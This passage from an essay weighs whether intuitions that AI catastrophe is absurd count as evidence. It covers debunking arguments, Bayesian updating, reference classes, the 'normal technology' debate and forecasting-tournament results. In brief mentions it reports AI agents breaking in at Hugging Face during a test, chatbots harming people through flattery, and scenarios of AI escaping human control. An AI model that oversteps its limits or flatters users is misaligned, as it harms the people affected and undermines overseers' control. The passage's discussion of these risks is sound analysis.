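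Newcomers at Harvard may have shifted more because they learned something or because they had fewer objections ready. To find out which, researchers could give one audience a sound argument and another the same argument with an important step replaced by a bad one. People who were learning would change their estimates less after the bad version. AI Impacts' decoy about music was a crude test of this kind, and its participants did not clearly pass.

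The Hugging Face break-in more plausibly counts as information, because it happened and is relevant to the argument for the risk. But someone writing a script to support regulation had no reason to mention how often agents stay within their limits. Engagious could have tested how much the facts themselves mattered by describing the incident to some groups in dry technical language and to others as a thriller.

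Another way to separate the effects of information from those of alarm would be to question participants again a month later. Those who had only been frightened would probably have drifted back towards their old views, while those who had learned a relevant fact would have more reason to keep their new ones. Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, and Ashkinaze and colleagues all measured effects soon after participants had read, listened or written.

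## When a sense of unreality is evidence

Psychological explanations of why AI catastrophe feels unreal are easy to turn into an argument that people should ignore the feeling. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to doubts about AI, it has three steps:

1. People doubt the risk because of a bias, such as treating whatever they can't picture as unlikely.
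2. The bias would make them doubt the risk just as much if it were real.
3. So their doubt is no evidence that the risk is small.

The first step requires evidence about the people in question, and much of that evidence is weak. Findings on psychological distance held up poorly in large replications, and the evidence that exponential growth bias affects how people think about AI comes mainly from one study. Even a real bias can explain only part of someone's doubt.

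The second step is to show that the shortcut misleads people about this kind of question, not only that they use it. This is harder than it looks, because most mental shortcuts, including judging by what comes to mind easily, work fairly well most of the time.

The third step follows only for people who have no other reason to doubt the risk. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is right, it doesn't refute Marx, because he gave reasons that anyone can assess without knowing about his skin. Thinking otherwise is the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a view with the reasons for it. Similarly, LeCun's work for an AI company doesn't make his calculation of how much data a child takes in any better or worse. But someone who calls AI catastrophe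 ridiculous and can't say why has offered only a feeling, so it is fair to ask where the feeling comes from.

Even a successful debunking argument would not show that the risk is real. Suppose a homeowner is confident her kitchen isn't on fire because the smoke alarm is silent, and then she finds that the alarm has no battery. She should stop relying on the silence, but she has no new reason to think there is a fire. Someone who learns that a bias caused her doubts about AI should return to the estimate her other evidence supports, which might still be very low.

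### The same argument against belief

Alarm about superhuman AI is also not evidence of danger if its cause would alarm people even if the AI were harmless. Critics have suggested that such causes include vivid stories, a habit of treating machines as people, the tendency of worried people to gather in the same communities, and the appeal of working on something important.

The influence of vivid stories on belief has the most evidence behind it, though little of that evidence concerns AI. Carroll's students were more inclined to expect an election result after picturing it, and the analysts at the 1982 conference rated the more detailed prediction as more probable. In AI Impacts' survey, some people seemed to respond simply to being given an argument, even one about music.

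The evidence on treating machines as people is much weaker. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the idea of evolution as a contest between species may owe something to humans' history as primates, and objects to applying it to AI. The paper presents no measurements. The usual argument for the risk also does not assume that an AI has human urges, since almost any aim gives a system a reason to gather resources. Treating machines as people can also be reassuring. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. She may have good grounds, but a critic could just as easily accuse her of imagining a machine with a human conscience.

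Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. They also say that in AI safety, a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They don't measure these effects, but selection can easily make agreement look more impressive than it is. Suppose 1,000 students read the argument for the risk, and the 50 who find it convincing become safety researchers. Whether the argument was good or bad, a survey would later find that every safety researcher was convinced, even though 95% of the students who read it were not.

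Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters of the same bias, because many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement. Their suspicion is a little surprising, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates than the AI specialists did. But they think even those estimates may be far too high, and that nobody could tell from the forecasters' records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. The other is better, but to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

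Those numbers apply only if the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and by a rough calculation the number falls to around 100,000 under either rule. That is still far more forecasts than anyone will make, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. Underestimates are easier to catch, because an event that a forecaster called practically impossible may happen. Underestimates of the risk of human extinction are an exception, because nobody would survive to score the forecast.

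The idea that people believe in the risk because it makes them feel important has the least support. Wennerberg only suspects that some doomsayers find the apocalypse thrilling, and Bengio said that wanting to feel good about his research inclined him to dismiss the risk. But anyone who accepts a debunking argument against doubters on similarly thin evidence should also accept this one against believers.

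### How much a feeling can show

The feeling that a warning is absurd can be weak evidence that it is false. Suppose that 1% of warnings like the one about AI are true, and that 90% of the false ones feel absurd. The strength of the evidence then depends on what share of the true ones also feel absurd.

Out of 10,000 such warnings, 100 would be true and 9,900 false, and 8,910 of the false ones (90%) would feel absurd. If 80% of the true warnings also felt absurd, 80 of the 8,990 warnings that felt absurd would be true, so the feeling would lower the probability that a warning is true only from 1% to about 0.9%. If just 10% of the true warnings felt absurd, 10 of 8,920 would be true, or about 0.1%.

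Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula:

new odds = old odds × (share of true warnings that feel absurd ÷ share of false warnings that feel absurd)

The table applies it to a starting estimate of 1% and to the 20% chance that Marta, the nurse from earlier examples, gives AI catastrophe. Every row assumes that 90% of false warnings feel absurd.

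| True warnings that feel absurd | New estimate, starting from 1% | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

In the first row, the feeling is equally common whether or not the warning is true, so it is not evidence either way. Debunking arguments claim that doubts are like this. In the last row, the feeling is strong evidence against the warning, and Marta should lower her estimate sharply unless she has already taken the feeling into account.

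People can easily count a sense of unreality twice when they estimate the risk of superhuman AI. Someone who put the risk at 1% because the idea sounded silly has already used that feeling as evidence, so she shouldn't lower her estimate again for the same reason.

If the feeling separates true warnings from false ones this well, its absence is evidence too. With the figures in the last row, 90 true warnings and 990 false ones would not feel absurd, so any one of them would have about an 8% chance of being true. Someone who trusts her own sense of absurdity should therefore take some notice when a person with equally good judgement doesn't find the same warning absurd.

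### Where good intuitions come from

Nobody has measured how often true and false warnings of this kind feel absurd, but research on expertise gives some idea of when to trust an intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, who was known for studying the errors of intuition, and Klein, who was known for studying its successes, agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

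An experienced clinician may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. She has seen thousands of patients, and she usually finds out within hours whether she was right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superhuman AI, which is as much a reason to doubt the intuitions of frightened researchers as those of people who laugh at them. A sense that the risk is absurd deserves weight only if people learned it from something else, most likely from other warnings.

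Anyone who dismissed every past prediction that humanity was about to end would have been right. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Scientists have also wrongly predicted catastrophes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

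The perfect record of failed predictions of human extinction is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record an exception. Some warnings also didn't come true because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the date fault behind the "millennium bug" before 1 January 2000, so the lack of serious disruption afterwards doesn't show that the warning was foolish.

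Warnings about disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test of whether to dismiss alarming predictions, because people are still around to see when such a warning was right. Epidemiologists warned about a respiratory pandemic for years before COVID-19. If the warning about AI resembles theirs, dismissing alarming predictions is much less reliable than the history of doomsday prophecies suggests. AI researchers argue from how their systems work, whereas William Miller took his date for the Second Coming from the Bible. But a sceptic can fairly point out that Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, was also a scientist.

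### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters call a group of similar past events a reference class, and they often start from how frequently something happened in it. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected many classes that might apply to superhuman AI and worked out the chance of human extinction by 2070 that each implied. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, the overall chance came out anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six. These are his weighted averages for four kinds of comparison:

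| Comparison | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species that met a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The highest of these is more than a thousand times the lowest, and each involves further choices. For earlier inventions, he used a standard formula for events that have not happened yet. If n threatening inventions have not ended humanity, the formula gives the next one a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) chance of doing so. No rule fixes how frightening an invention must have been to count, so someone who counts 10 gets 4.5%, while someone who counts 100 gets 0.5%.

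Richards and colleagues reject the comparison with species. They know of no case, apart from humans, of a more intelligent species wiping out a less intelligent one. They note that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction, and that many of the lost species were probably more intelligent than plants. Species that destroy others compete with them for resources, hunt them or change their environment, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI currently does none of these. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. That dependence would end once machines could do the same work, but Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time and to give people many chances to step in.

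Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that no reference class applies. They contrast AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often large ones should occur, but there is no series of small AI takeovers to extrapolate from. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the failed prophecies are not a suitable reference class either, so their argument removes a reason for calm as well as a reason for alarm.

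Their conclusion is about policy. They think a government must be able to justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess presented as a probability is no justification. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a good rule for governments, but it gives an individual no reason to think the risk is low. One reader objected that uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how they could then be confident that restricting AI was likely to make the risk worse.

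The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prediction, makes a similar case. She told The Irish Times in 2026 that predictions are guesses, and that people's wishes influence them. In the book, she writes that estimates of AI risk are "all over the place because we are clueless". The newspaper contrasts two forecasts. One, from nine forecasters, gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. The other, from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, gave a far lower chance of extinction by 2100. Part of the gap comes from asking about different outcomes and dates, but much of the disagreement is real. It shows that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, but not which ones. Véliz thinks the lower figures are probably closer, but cluelessness alone is not a reason to think so.

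She also argues that panic over such forecasts increases danger, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. That could be a good reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it is not evidence for or against the forecasts.

### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason for calm that doesn't depend on old prophecies. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Before a more capable model can change much, someone has to build a useful product with it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the costs of the delay are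 well known.

The slow pace gives people many chances to prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an AI could remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They compare AI to electricity, so they don't expect it to be trivial, but they say the world in 2027 will look pretty much like 2025. If they are right, people who feel that next year will be much like this one are roughly correct.

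The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can be safe by controlling AI without giving it the right aims. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

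The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim that risks arrive with deployment, because the agents did their damage during a test. It also counts against another claim in the guide, that controlling AI without giving it the right aims doesn't seem particularly hard. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that ordinary security measures would have prevented it. Still, someone who has watched offices take years to adopt new software has good evidence of how slowly people adopt things, but much less evidence about a system that acts before anyone adopts it.

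### How forecasts of AI turned out

People can check earlier expectations about how fast AI would improve, even though they can't check their intuitions about superhuman AI. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in forecasting AI's scores on standard tests, such as the MATH set of competition problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters by the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd did best.

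A larger test came from the 2022 tournament on existential risks. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress AI later made.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
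|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

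Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by always predicting no change, or by always predicting that current trends would continue. Predicting no change is close to the ordinary feeling that life will go on as before. It did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly, but it would have been badly wrong about AI's test scores.

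Other AI forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, and say this has not happened. They also discuss a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describing what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology were very accurate, but he has conceded that those about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction. Even on the technology, the most alarmed forecasters have sometimes expected progress too soon. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in late 2025 before bringing them forward again.

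People who dismissed warnings about AI because rapid progress seemed absurd have a poor record of predicting what AI would be able to do, at least in tests.

### Capability and danger

Being better at forecasting AI's abilities doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the study could have missed a modest link, but its results don't suggest that either the worried or the calm participants were generally better forecasters.

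One reason is that the chance of catastrophe depends on two estimates:

chance of catastrophe = chance of superhuman AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose a sceptic gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.2%. If she raises the first figure to 60% after AI wins gold at the Olympiad, her overall estimate triples to 0.6%. Even if she became certain that superhuman AI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 1% unless she also changed the second figure. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 debate already thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, and they still put the risk far below 1%.

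The second figure depends on what AI systems would want, whether people could control them, and how governments and companies would respond. These are partly questions about society, which is where Kokotajlo's predictions went wrong. But his errors don't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because people can fail to predict real harms as well as predict ones that never come. Narayanan and Kapoor say the harm flattering chatbots have done to some people surprised most observers.

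More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, people who doubted that AI would become so capable will have been wrong again. People who expected AGI but thought humans would keep control of it will have to judge their view by how the AGI systems behave.
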